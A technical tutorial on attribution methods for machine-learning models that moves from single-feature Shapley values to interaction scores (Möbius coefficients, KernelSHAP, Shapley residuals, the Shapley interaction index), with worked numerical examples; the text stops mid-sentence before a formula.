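# Attribution order: from scores for single features to scores for interactions

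## What an attribution method is and what its order counts

An attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring parts of the input. Suppose a sentiment classifier outputs a number for how favourable a film review is. An attribution method divides that number among the words to show which ones raised or lowered it. The simplest methods score each word separately. Others also score pairs, triples or larger groups, since a model may respond to a combination of words in a way that no single word accounts for.

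The order k of an attribution method is the size of the largest group of input parts that can have its own score. At order 1, each score belongs to one part, and the result is a feature attribution. At order 2 or above, groups also have scores, and the result is an interaction attribution.

Negation is the usual example. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, argue that negation in a sentiment model should appear as an interaction between a word like "not" and the word it modifies, and that a network with no detectable interaction of this kind needs fixing. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Feature attributions give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", though neither word is praise. Both words made the prediction more positive, but their separate scores don't show that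 they did so as a pair.

### Features, baselines and the value function

A feature is any unit of input that can receive a score, such as a word, a sentence, an image patch, or a column of a table. The number of features is written n. The sentence about acting has n = 6 if the features are words, and n = 1 if the whole sentence is one feature. Nothing in the model determines which of these to use.

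Many methods find out what a feature does by removing it and running the model again. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 methods that work this way and described each by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to observe, and how to summarise the results. The order of an attribution depends on the summary, since one can use the same runs to compute a score for each word or for each pair of words.

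When a method removes a feature, something usually has to fill the gap, because most models cannot run on an incomplete input. Kang and colleagues replace a word with a mask token. Covert and colleagues collected methods that set pixels to zero, blur them, average the model's output over many substitute values, or train a separate model for every subset of features. The simplest general approach is to use a baseline, a reference input whose values represent absent features, such as a black image or the average row of a table.

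Given a baseline, the value function v(S) is the model's output when the features in the set S keep their real values and all the others take their baseline values. So v of the full set is the ordinary output, and v(∅), for the empty set, is the output at the baseline. Kang and colleagues instead use S for the masked words, which swaps the roles of kept and masked features in every formula. In their sentiment example, the output is the logit of the positive class, a raw score that the model computes before converting it into a probability. Masking "never" alone turns that score from positive to negative.

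The output of v must be a single number, but a model that writes text does not return one. Kang and colleagues therefore keep the model's original answer fixed and measure how likely the model is to produce that answer from the masked input.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three common kinds of value function. One uses a single baseline, as above. An interventional value function averages over many baselines drawn from some distribution. A conditional value function averages only over values compatible with the features kept. For example, if "city" is masked and "country" is kept, the "city" column takes only values compatible with that country. The interventional and conditional versions agree when the features are independent, but generally not otherwise.

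Since n features have 2ⁿ subsets, v amounts to a list of 2ⁿ numbers. An attribution summarizes that list, and its order limits how much of the list's structure the summary can preserve.

### Two definitions, and one example worked through

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) defines a baseline attribution method as a function that takes an input x, a baseline x′ and a model F, and returns one real number for each of the n features. A kth-order baseline interaction method takes the same three arguments and returns one real number for each set of at most k features.

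These definitions specify only the form of a method's output, so a method that returned zero for every feature would satisfy them. Further conditions on the values, usually called axioms, make a method useful.

When k = 1, the two definitions are nearly the same. The sets of at most one feature are the n single-feature sets and the empty set, so a first-order interaction method returns n + 1 numbers. The number for the empty set belongs to no feature and is typically the output at the baseline. Without it, n numbers remain, one per feature. Feature attribution is therefore the lowest-order case of interaction attribution and needs no separate theory.

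Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate order 2 with the model

F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₁x₃ − 15,

at the input (1, 1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0, 0). A second-order method returns seven numbers here: one for the empty set, three for single features and three for pairs. A reasonable method might report −15 for the empty set, 2 for {1}, −3 for {2}, 1 for {1, 3}, and zero for {3}, {1, 2} and {2, 3}.

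We can check these by masking. At the baseline, the model outputs −15. Keeping only feature 1 raises the output to −13, while keeping only feature 3 leaves it at −15. Keeping both raises it to −12, which is 3 above the baseline. Feature 1 alone accounts for 2 of that increase, and the remaining 1 appears only when both features are present.

The scores for the non-empty sets sum to 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, which equals the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, since F is −15 at both points. A method satisfies completeness if these two quantities are always equal. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and it comes from cost-sharing problems, where the shares have to add up to the bill. In this example the output does not change, yet the explanation contains three nonzero effects, which cancel.

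An attribution of order 1 for the same model has no score for {1, 3}. Completeness still requires a total of zero, so the 1 has to go to single features. The triples (3, −3, 0), (2, −3, 1) and (2.5, −3, 0.5) all satisfy completeness. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory and the best-known feature attribution, gives the last of these because it splits the interaction evenly. But a reader who sees the score 2.5 for feature 1 can't tell whether it comes from the term 2.5x₁ or from the term 2x₁ plus half of a product with something else.

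### "Up to k" and "exactly k"

The meaning of "order" varies between papers, and sometimes within one paper. Dhamdhere and colleagues use "order of explanation" for the maximum size k of the feature sets they score, and they score all sets up to that size. They also use the order of an interaction to mean the exact number of features in it. An explanation of order 3 can therefore contain interactions of order 2.

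Software also uses "order" in both senses. In the Python package presented in *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024), a user who sets a maximum order of 3 gets scores for single features, pairs and triples, but a further command for "order 3" values returns only the triples. *Faith-Shap* (2022) avoids this ambiguity by using the phrase "maximum interaction order". *The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) lists several methods with their orders, using "up to k-th order" for methods that cover all sizes up to k and "k-th order" for a method that scores a set of exactly k features.

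Defining order by the largest group size scored gives order 3 both to a method that scores only triples and to one that scores single features, pairs and triples. But for 20 features, the first returns 1,140 numbers and the second returns 1,350. "Order" also has an unrelated meaning, as in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), where it is the number of other features present when the interaction of a pair is measured.

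### The Möbius coefficients

In the polynomial above one could read the interaction off the formula. A neural network offers no such formula, only the values v(S), and so one needs a way to get from those values to the part that belongs to each set. The Möbius transform does this. The Möbius coefficient m(S) is the part of v(S) that no smaller subset of S accounts for. One computes it from the bottom up: m(∅) is v(∅), and for any larger set one takes v(S) and subtracts the coefficients of all its smaller subsets. The same thing in a single formula is

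m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself, and |S| is the number of features in S.

In this invented example, a sentiment model is given only some of the words "never" (feature 1), "fails" (feature 2) and "impress" (feature 3), and returns the following scores.

| Words kept | S | v(S) | m(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ∅ | 0 | 0 |
| never | {1} | −1 | −1 |
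| fails | {2} | −2 | −2 |
| impress | {3} | 3 | 3 |
| never, fails | {1, 2} | 1 | 4 |
| never, impress | {1, 3} | 2 | 0 |
| fails, impress | {2, 3} | 1 | 0 |
| never, fails, impress | {1, 2, 3} | 7 | 3 |

For single words, the coefficient is the change from the empty input. For "never" and "fails" together, v is 1. Their separate effects sum to −1 − 2 = −3, so the coefficient is 1 − (−3) = 4. For "never" and "impress", the separate effects sum to −1 + 3 = 2, which equals the model's output, so the coefficient is 0. The coefficient for "fails" and "impress" is also 0, because the output equals −2 + 3 = 1. For all three words, the coefficients of the smaller sets sum to −1 − 2 + 3 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 4. The output is 7, so the coefficient of the triple is 7 − 4 = 3.

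A positive coefficient for a pair indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy. A triple's coefficient can be read as the change in two features' interaction when the third is present. In this made-up model, when "impress" is absent from the sentence, "never" and "fails" together add 4 beyond their separate effects. When "impress" is present, "never" changes the output from 3 to 2, "fails" changes it from 3 to 1, and both together change it from 3 to 7. The separate changes predict a loss of 3, but the output gains 4, so the interaction is 7. The triple's coefficient is the difference, 7 − 4 = 3, which is positive because "impress" strengthens the interaction between "never" and "fails".

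Game theorists call these coefficients Harsanyi dividends, and Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld show that their Möbius score is the same quantity. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the idea to continuous inputs and call the result a synergy function. In their example, F = a + bx₁² + c sin x₂ + dx₁x₂² with both baselines at zero, the empty set gets a, feature 1 gets bx₁², feature 2 gets c sin x₂, and the pair gets dx₁x₂². Order is the number of features an effect involves, regardless of powers or curvature. Any function of x₁ alone, however complicated, is therefore an effect of one feature, while x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ is an effect of a pair.

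Why should anyone accept this particular decomposition? One reason is that it loses nothing. For any set T, adding up the coefficients of all subsets of T gives back v(T), and as Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, note, no other assignment of numbers to sets has this property. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn arrive at the same place from axioms. They consider methods of order n, which score every set, and impose four conditions:

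- The scores satisfy completeness.
- A set that contains a feature the model ignores scores zero.
- If the output never changes while all features outside S sit at their baselines, then S scores zero.
- Adding to the model a function for which S scores zero leaves the score of S as it was.

The Möbius transform is the only method that meets all four. The proof works from small sets to large ones. When only one feature can vary, every other set scores zero, so completeness determines that feature's score. When two can vary, their single scores are already known, so completeness determines the score of the pair. The same argument extends to larger sets.

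The case for the transform depends on the third condition, which treats the baseline as a state of absence. If the features of S change nothing while everything else is absent, then they have no interaction of their own. This is a sensible reading of "absent", but it is sound only to the extent that the baseline represents absence.

In the three-word example, the single coefficients are −1, −2 and 3, which sum to 0. The pairs add 4 and the triple adds 3, for a total of 7. If the list were cut off at order 1, the scores would be correct about each word in isolation but would account for none of the difference between the output of 7 and the baseline output of 0. Cutting at order 2 would leave 3 unexplained. A method that satisfies completeness cannot drop the higher-order terms in this way. At order 1 it has to distribute the pairs' 4 and the triple's 3 among the three words, and at order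 2 it has to distribute the triple's 3 among the words and pairs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that a range of methods differ only in their rule for this distribution.

### How many scores there are

A higher-order attribution captures more of the structure but requires more scores. For n features, the number of non-empty sets with at most k members is n for k = 1 and n + n(n − 1)/2 for k = 2, and it grows roughly as nᵏ when k is much smaller than n.

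| Number of features | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 21 | 41 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,500 | 166,667,500 |

A table with 20 columns has 210 scores at order 2, which fit in a chart. A prompt of 1,000 words has half a million scores at order 2 and about 167 million at order 3, too many for a person to read and so many that a computer can barely list them one by one. Kang and colleagues observe that existing methods for interactions go through all of these feature sets, and that the benchmarks for such methods stop at about 20 features. At the highest order, k = n, there are 2ⁿ coefficients. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues write that this number alone makes them hard to interpret (*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, 2024).

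Lowering the order reduces the number of scores a method returns, but does not by itself reduce the number of model runs needed to compute them exactly. Exact Shapley values have order 1, so there are only n of them, but without knowledge of the model's structure, computing them requires v(S) for every subset S, as the full Möbius transform does. With 20 features, that is about a million runs for one explanation.

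Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Muschalik and colleagues study graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring nodes of a graph. Their algorithm explains a prediction about a molecule with 30 atoms in 7,693 runs, where brute force would take about a billion. It needs far fewer because atoms far apart in the molecule cannot interact inside the kind of network they study, so most of the coefficients are zero.

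### Whether an interaction exists depends on the set-up

The interactions an attribution method finds depend on the model, the baseline, the way features are removed and the choice of what counts as a feature, however high the method's order.

Sarpong and Commey give an example in which changing only the baseline removes an interaction. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), keeping either feature alone gives 0 and keeping both gives 1. So the coefficients m({1}) and m({2}) are 0, m({1, 2}) is 1, and the whole output is a pair effect. Then change the baseline to (1, 0). Feature 1 has the same value at the input and at the baseline, so masking it changes nothing, and keeping feature 2 alone gives f(1, 1) = 1. The coefficients become 0 for feature 1, 1 for feature 2 and 0 for the pair. Sarpong and Commey consider both answers valid, since each compares the input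 with a different baseline.

Fumagalli and colleagues give the general formula. If the model contains a term βx₁x₂ and the baseline is (b₁, b₂), then the pair effect is β(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). The rest of the product adds βb₂(x₁ − b₁) to the single effect of feature 1, βb₁(x₂ − b₂) to the single effect of feature 2, and the remainder to the constant. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5) in the example, the pair effect, each single effect and the baseline output are all 0.25.

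A badly chosen baseline can also make effects appear. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, consider the function w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the input (3, 4). With the baseline (2, 3), the only effect is a pair effect of size w. With the baseline (1, 1), the same output splits into 2w for the empty set, −4w for feature 1, −3w for feature 2 and 6w for the pair, which still sum to w. Ren and colleagues prove that for a pure product of this kind, each additional wrong baseline value can double the number of non-zero coefficients.

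They also measured the problem on image classifiers, using a ratio that is small when masking removes the original effects and introduces few new ones. On handwritten digits, setting pixels to zero was the worst of the methods they tried, with a ratio of 1.17, and using the mean pixel value gave 0.30. On a set of small colour photographs, the mean was the worst at 0.80, and zero gave 0.66. Baselines that they learned from the model did best on both, at 0.22 and 0.12. That last result deserves some caution, since they trained the baselines to make the explanation simple and the ratio measures much the same thing. The reversal between zero and the mean does not depend on the learned baselines, and it suggests that no default is safe. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that some models may have no baseline that represents absence, in which case explanations of this type may not suit those models.

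How features are removed affects the interactions found, even for a model with no product in it. Take f = x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), and suppose both features have mean 0 and variance 1, follow a joint normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5. With the means as a baseline, there is no interaction. With a conditional value function, fixing x₁ = 1 raises the expected value of x₂ to 0.5, so v({1}) = 1.5, and likewise v({2}) = 1.5. Both together give 2, so the pair's coefficient is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1, which agrees with the formula of Fumagalli and colleagues for linear models. The −1 comes from redundancy in the data, since each feature helps predict the other. Whether an explanation of the model should include this redundancy depends on what one wants to know, but a reader who sees only "interaction: −1" may well look for its source in the model instead of the data.

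The order needed to capture everything also depends on the choice of features. In the three-word example, suppose we treat "never fails" as one feature because it is a fixed phrase. Now n = 2. The phrase alone gives 1, "impress" alone gives 3, and both together give 7, so the coefficients are 1 for the phrase, 3 for "impress" and 3 for the pair. The phrase's score of 1 combines the old single effects of "never" and "fails", −1 and −2, with their interaction of 4. The old triple effect has become a pair effect, so an attribution of order 2 now captures everything, where before it took order 3.

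Tables offer the same freedom. Muschalik and colleagues mention latitude and longitude in their account of the shapiq package, since the two give an exact location only in combination. If the table stored location in one column, a model's use of it would count as a single-feature effect. So when two studies report interactions of different orders, part of the difference may come from how each divided the input into features.

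Such decisions are often made early, where readers of the explanation don't see them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that people read a score as a statement about a person's age or income, although the method computed it from a representation chosen in an earlier step. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) makes a related point about SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on the Shapley value, and notes that a high score for a protected feature such as age or race may raise legal concerns. The size of the effect is less clear. The 2026 study replaced numerical values with coarse bins and found that importance rankings barely changed. For LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the output on randomly altered inputs, running the method a second time changed the ranking more than the binning did. This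 is reassuring about the ranking of single features under one mild change of representation. Merging two features is a larger change, and its effect on the scores follows from arithmetic, as with "never fails".

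## The Shapley value: one score per feature

Any method of order 1 that satisfies completeness has to distribute interactions among single features, and the Shapley value is the standard rule for doing so. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide the total earnings of a group of players among its members, based on the amount v(S) that any group S of them can earn by working together. The rule gives an attribution when the features are treated as the players and the model's output on a masked input as a group's earnings.

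The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S, the change in output when feature i joins the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orderings of the features in which the members of S come first, then i, then everything else. So if one adds the features one at a time in a random order, φᵢ is the average change in output at the moment when feature i enters.

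The three words in the example, "never", "fails" and "impress", can be added in six orders. Each row below shows how much the output changes as each word is added.

| Order of entry | never | fails | impress |
|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails, impress | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| never, impress, fails | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| fails, never, impress | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| fails, impress, never | 6 | −2 | 3 |
| impress, never, fails | −1 | 5 | 3 |
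| impress, fails, never | 6 | −2 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Every row sums to 7, the output on the full sentence, and so do the averages. "Never" scores +2, although on its own it lowers the output by 1. It raises the output only when it enters after "fails".

### Four axioms and the equal split

Averaging over orderings may look like an arbitrary choice. The usual justification is that no other rule meets four conditions, which Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, list as follows:

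- The scores satisfy completeness.
- A feature that never changes the output, whichever others are present, scores zero.
- Two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get the same score.
- If one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The proof is short, and it also shows what happens to interactions. Take a very simple model that outputs 1 when all the features in some set S are present, and 0 otherwise. Features outside S never change the output, so they score zero. The members of S are interchangeable, so they have equal scores. By completeness those scores sum to 1, so each member gets 1/|S|. Now, any value function is a constant plus a weighted sum of simple models of this kind, one for each non-empty set, and the weights are the Möbius coefficients m(S). The fourth condition therefore leaves only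 one possible answer:

φᵢ = Σ m(S) / |S|, summed over all sets S that contain i.

This is John Harsanyi's result that each coefficient is split equally among the members of its set. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) derives it from the orderings. When feature i enters, the output changes by the sum of the coefficients of all the sets that i completes. Feature i completes S only if it is the last member of S to enter. In a random ordering, each member is equally likely to be last, so i receives the coefficient m(S) with probability 1/|S|.

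In the three-word example the coefficients were −1, −2 and 3 for the single words, 4 for "never" with "fails", and 3 for the triple. Splitting them gives

- never: −1 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 2
- fails: −2 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 1
- impress: 3 + 3/3 = 4.

So the +2 for "never" is the sum of −1 from the word itself and +3 from its interactions, though the total doesn't show this split.

### From game theory to SHAP

Statisticians used the Shapley value well before it became popular in machine learning. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) applied it to linear regression with correlated predictors, which meant training a new model for every subset of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014) avoided retraining by filling in absent features with values from the training data, and sampled orderings instead of using all of them. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) independently proposed nearly the same sampling scheme.

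Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these methods together with three others that had no apparent connection to game theory: LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last two pass scores backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee observed that all six explain a model with a simpler model of the form

g(S) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, summed over the features i in S.

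They then proved that only one explanation of this form satisfies a set of conditions slightly different from Shapley's. They required completeness, which they called local accuracy. They also required that absent features score zero, and that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every set as before. They named these scores SHAP values. A thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), later corrected parts of their proofs. Lundberg and Lee had argued that a symmetry condition was unnecessary, but the thesis assumes a restricted one.

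The Shapley value is unique only once v is fixed, and "SHAP" refers to more than one v. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a conditional value function, then approximate it by treating the features as independent, which gives the interventional version. Kumar and colleagues compare the Shapley values these two functions produce for the model x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 1), when both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation α. The interventional scores are 1 and 3, matching the model's weights. The conditional scores are 1 + α and 3 − α, so at a correlation of 0.8 they are 1.8 and 2.2.

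### LIME and KernelSHAP: fitting an additive model

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, scores features by regression instead of by dividing earnings. It masks random subsets of the input and runs the model on each masked input. It then fits the additive model g to the outputs by weighted least squares, giving more weight to masked inputs closer to the original and usually adding a penalty for using many features. The coefficients of g are the features' scores.

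LIME's weights are heuristic. Since g has the same form as a Shapley explanation, Lundberg and Lee looked for weights that would make the fit return Shapley values, an idea they had already put forward in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). The answer is to drop the penalty and to weight each set S by

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. They call the method KernelSHAP. For the empty set and the full set the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit has to match the model exactly at those two points. This is how completeness enters. Among the other sets, the very small and the very large ones count most. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature, or all but one, has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. Lundberg and Lee found while preparing their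 paper that econometricians had published an equivalent formulation in 1988.

With three features, the formula gives every partial mask the same weight, 1/3, so the example is easy to check. The table compares the model's outputs with two additive fits. The KernelSHAP fit gives scores of 2, 1 and 4. The other fit weights all eight masks equally and does not have to match the model's output exactly for any of them. It is a simplified stand-in for LIME, which would give more weight to masks close to the full sentence.

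| Words kept | Model | KernelSHAP fit | Equal-weight fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −1.75 |
| never | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| fails | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| impress | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| never, fails | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| never, impress | 2 | 6 | 3.75 |
| fails, impress | 1 | 5 | 2.75 |
| never, fails, impress | 7 | 7 | 4.5 |

The equal-weight fit has the scores 1.75, 0.75 and 3.75. They sum to 6.25, and with its constant of −1.75 the fit predicts only 4.5 for the full sentence. The KernelSHAP fit is correct for the full sentence and the empty one, but too high for every partial sentence.

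A common measure of faithfulness is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs on masked inputs that the scores predict. Over these eight inputs, it is 0.66 for the equal-weight fit and −0.02 for the Shapley scores, so guessing the average output every time would be slightly more accurate than using the Shapley scores. The gap will often be smaller, because this example has unusually strong interactions for its size. But an additive explanation of a model with interactions may have to give up some completeness to be more faithful on masked inputs, or vice versa.

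KernelSHAP also uses model runs efficiently, because every run helps to estimate every score. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of its 100. It needed fewer runs than sampling orderings did to reach similar accuracy.

### Two models with the same scores

Now consider a second model that adds up the scores in the KernelSHAP column for whichever words are present: 2 for "never", 1 for "fails" and 4 for "impress". It has no interactions, so its Shapley values are also 2, 1 and 4. The two models have the same Shapley values and the same outputs for the full sentence and the empty input, but their outputs differ for every other input. If we delete "never" from the full sentence, the additive model's output falls from 7 to 5, while the original model's output falls from 7 to 1. If we keep only "never", the additive model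 returns 2 and the original model returns −1.

Many other models also have the scores 2, 1 and 4. With v(∅) fixed at 0, three words leave seven outputs free, and the three scores impose only three constraints on them, so the models with these scores form a four-dimensional family. With 20 features, there are 1,048,575 free outputs and 20 constraints. This is why, as *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) points out, we cannot use individual Shapley values to assess synergy or redundancy between features.

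Kumar and colleagues give two models that show the same problem, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃. If the features are independent with mean zero, every feature scores 1 in both models at the input (1, 1, 1). But a small increase in x₂ from that input has the same effect as an equal increase in x₁ in the first model, and twice the effect in the second.

Their other example shows why this could matter. A hypothetical admissions model computes g + d − 2dg, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. It admits applicants whose result is above zero. A woman applying to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected, while a man applying to the same department gets 2 and is admitted. If both variables have mean zero, the woman's Shapley value for gender is 0, because it averages gender's contribution of +1 when the department is unknown and −1 when it is known.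 An auditor who took the zero to mean that gender played no part would be wrong.

People sometimes divide credit in the same way, though. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to explain a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley values are 1 and 1. The most common human answer agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. Lundberg and Lee count this in favour of SHAP, and it is fair evidence about how people share out a total. But the two scores of +1 don't show that either symptom alone would have given a score of 5, or that the interaction between the symptoms is −8.

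### Measuring the loss with Shapley residuals

If all of a feature's marginal contributions are the same, its Shapley value describes it completely. Kumar and colleagues measure how far a feature is from this case. They treat the 2ⁿ subsets as the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two subsets that differ by one feature. Each edge that adds feature i corresponds to one marginal contribution of i. The marginal contributions are 3, 3, 3 and 6 for "impress" and −1, −1, 3 and 6 for "never".

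The next step uses a decomposition by Stern and Tettenhorst (2019). For each feature i, it fits a function vᵢ on the corners of the cube by least squares. The fit brings the changes in vᵢ as close as possible to the marginal contributions of i along the edges that add i, and to zero along all other edges. The change in vᵢ from the empty set to the full set is exactly the Shapley value of i. The errors left over from the fit, one number per edge, form the Shapley residual of i. This residual is zero if feature i does not interact with any other feature, and all the residuals are zero only if the model's outputs on masked inputs are additive.

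To compare features, Kumar and colleagues divide the length of the residual by the length of the vector of marginal contributions, which gives a number between 0 and 1. In the three-word example, this ratio is 0.61 for "never", 0.69 for "fails" and 0.24 for "impress". In the additive model with the same scores, it is 0 for all three words, so the residuals distinguish the two models. Because "impress" has the lowest ratio in the three-word example, its score comes closest to describing what the word adds whichever other words are present.

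They also tried the method on a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. The tree is very accurate on test data, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.991. For one input, with a light reading of 320 at hour 10, the average prediction is 0.24. Knowing the light level alone raises it to 0.40, but once the hour is known, adding the light level lowers the prediction from 0.25 to 0.01. The Shapley value of light is the average of these changes, +0.16 and −0.24, which is −0.04. This small value makes light look unimportant, but the large residual indicates that it matters.

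A single feature's residual does not show which other features it interacts with. Residuals for sets of features can help. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, for example, the residual of {x₂, x₃} is zero because those two features interact only with each other. But finding such sets can mean checking many of them. The exact calculation also requires every value of v, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions when they see residuals, and they say residuals may be as hard to interpret as Shapley values.

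### The impossibility theorems

A user might want to infer from a feature's score how the model behaves, for example whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP, such inferences can be no better than random guessing.

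As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note, the Shapley value uses the model's output only at points where each feature has either its input value or its baseline value. The curve between these points and the slope at the input therefore do not affect the scores. For example, take the models x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₁² + x₂, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). In both models, moving either feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, so each feature scores 1. But at the input, a small increase in x₁ raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second, whose slope in x₁ there is 3 − 4 = −1.

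Neither model contains an interaction. The counterexamples in the preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) are also sums of single-feature functions. So this failure is separate from the loss of interactions, and higher-order scores do not fix it. In the example, both models have a pair coefficient of zero, and their full Möbius transforms are identical.

The theorems assume a model class rich enough to contain functions that bend in this way. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere. For SHAP, the result covers only the interventional version. The theorems also do not establish that scores are useless for every purpose, or that they mislead on any particular trained network. The scores divide up the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, and some users want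 to know about that difference. The Shapley value satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorems concern what one can infer from a method that does. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once, is therefore too loose. For questions about local behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the much simpler method of changing the feature and running the model again.

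*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on different features. This limit on single-feature explanations arises from having several models to choose between, whereas the equal split loses information even about a single model.

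### The case for one score per feature

Defenders of Shapley values have mostly accepted that the scores must be used with care. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) reports that some critics thought Shapley values an awkward fit for interpretability, and that one study found many professional data scientists misread them. Chen and colleagues replied in 2020 that the general approach is sound, but that users have to work out which version suits their problem.

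One argument for staying at order 1 is that the explanation stays short. For someone who needs a first impression of which words mattered, a list of single-word scores that include the interactions without showing them separately may be more useful than a complete account that is too long to read.

Another argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies its axioms. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, treat the axioms as strong theoretical support. Climate modellers who wanted to divide a simulated change among its causes arrived at the same rule in two ways, by averaging over orderings and by sharing out interactions equally. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* proves that the two methods agree for any number of factors. The argument has some weight, but it relies heavily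 on the symmetry axiom. An equal split is a sensible way to settle a bill, but it carries little information about a model, since every member of an interaction gets the same share whatever the model does between the baseline and the input. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) makes this criticism. It divides each feature's change into small steps and treats every step as a separate player, so that the shares can differ. In the limit, this leads to a path-based method related to Integrated Gradients.

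The argument for using one score per feature is strongest when the model is additive, or close to it. In an additive model, each score is the feature's own effect, and the n scores predict the output on every masked input exactly. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the score is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. An additive model can also be nonlinear, with a separate curve for each feature. It still has no interactions, so its Möbius coefficients above order 1 are all zero, and computing them would add nothing to the explanation.

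## The Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values

The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over the possible sets of other features present, much as the Shapley value averages a single feature's contribution. An attribution of order 2 could instead report each pair's Möbius coefficient, but this measures the interaction only when all other features are absent. In the three-word example, it doesn't reflect that "never" and "fails" interact more strongly when "impress" is present.

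To measure the interactions that Shapley values do not show, Grabisch and Roubens (1999) derived the Shapley interaction index from axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*.

### From a pair in one context to any set

Take two features i and j and a context T, meaning a set of other features that are present. The discrete derivative of the pair at T is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

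This is the marginal contribution of j when i is present, minus its marginal contribution when i is absent. Swapping i and j gives the same number. For "never" and "fails" there are two contexts. Without "impress", the derivative is 4, as before, and with "impress" it is 7 − 2 − 1 + 3 = 7.

The index gives each context of t features the weight 1 / [(n − 1) × C(n − 2, t)]. Every context size therefore has the same total weight, divided equally among the contexts of that size. With three features, each pair has two contexts with weight 1/2 each, so the pair "never" and "fails" scores 5.5. Each of the other two pairs has a derivative of 0 in one context and 3 in the other, so it scores 1.5.

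For a larger set S, the discrete derivative adds and subtracts the outputs for all subsets L of S:

Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L).

The index I(S) is the average of Δ_S(T) over all contexts T outside S, with weights 1 / [(n − |S| + 1) × C(n − |S|, |T|)]. If S is a single feature, the index is the Shapley value. If S contains all the features, the only context is the empty one, and the index equals the Möbius coefficient, which is 3 for the three words.

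A derivative at T is also the sum of the Möbius coefficients of S and of every larger set formed by adding features from T. Averaging gives a short formula:

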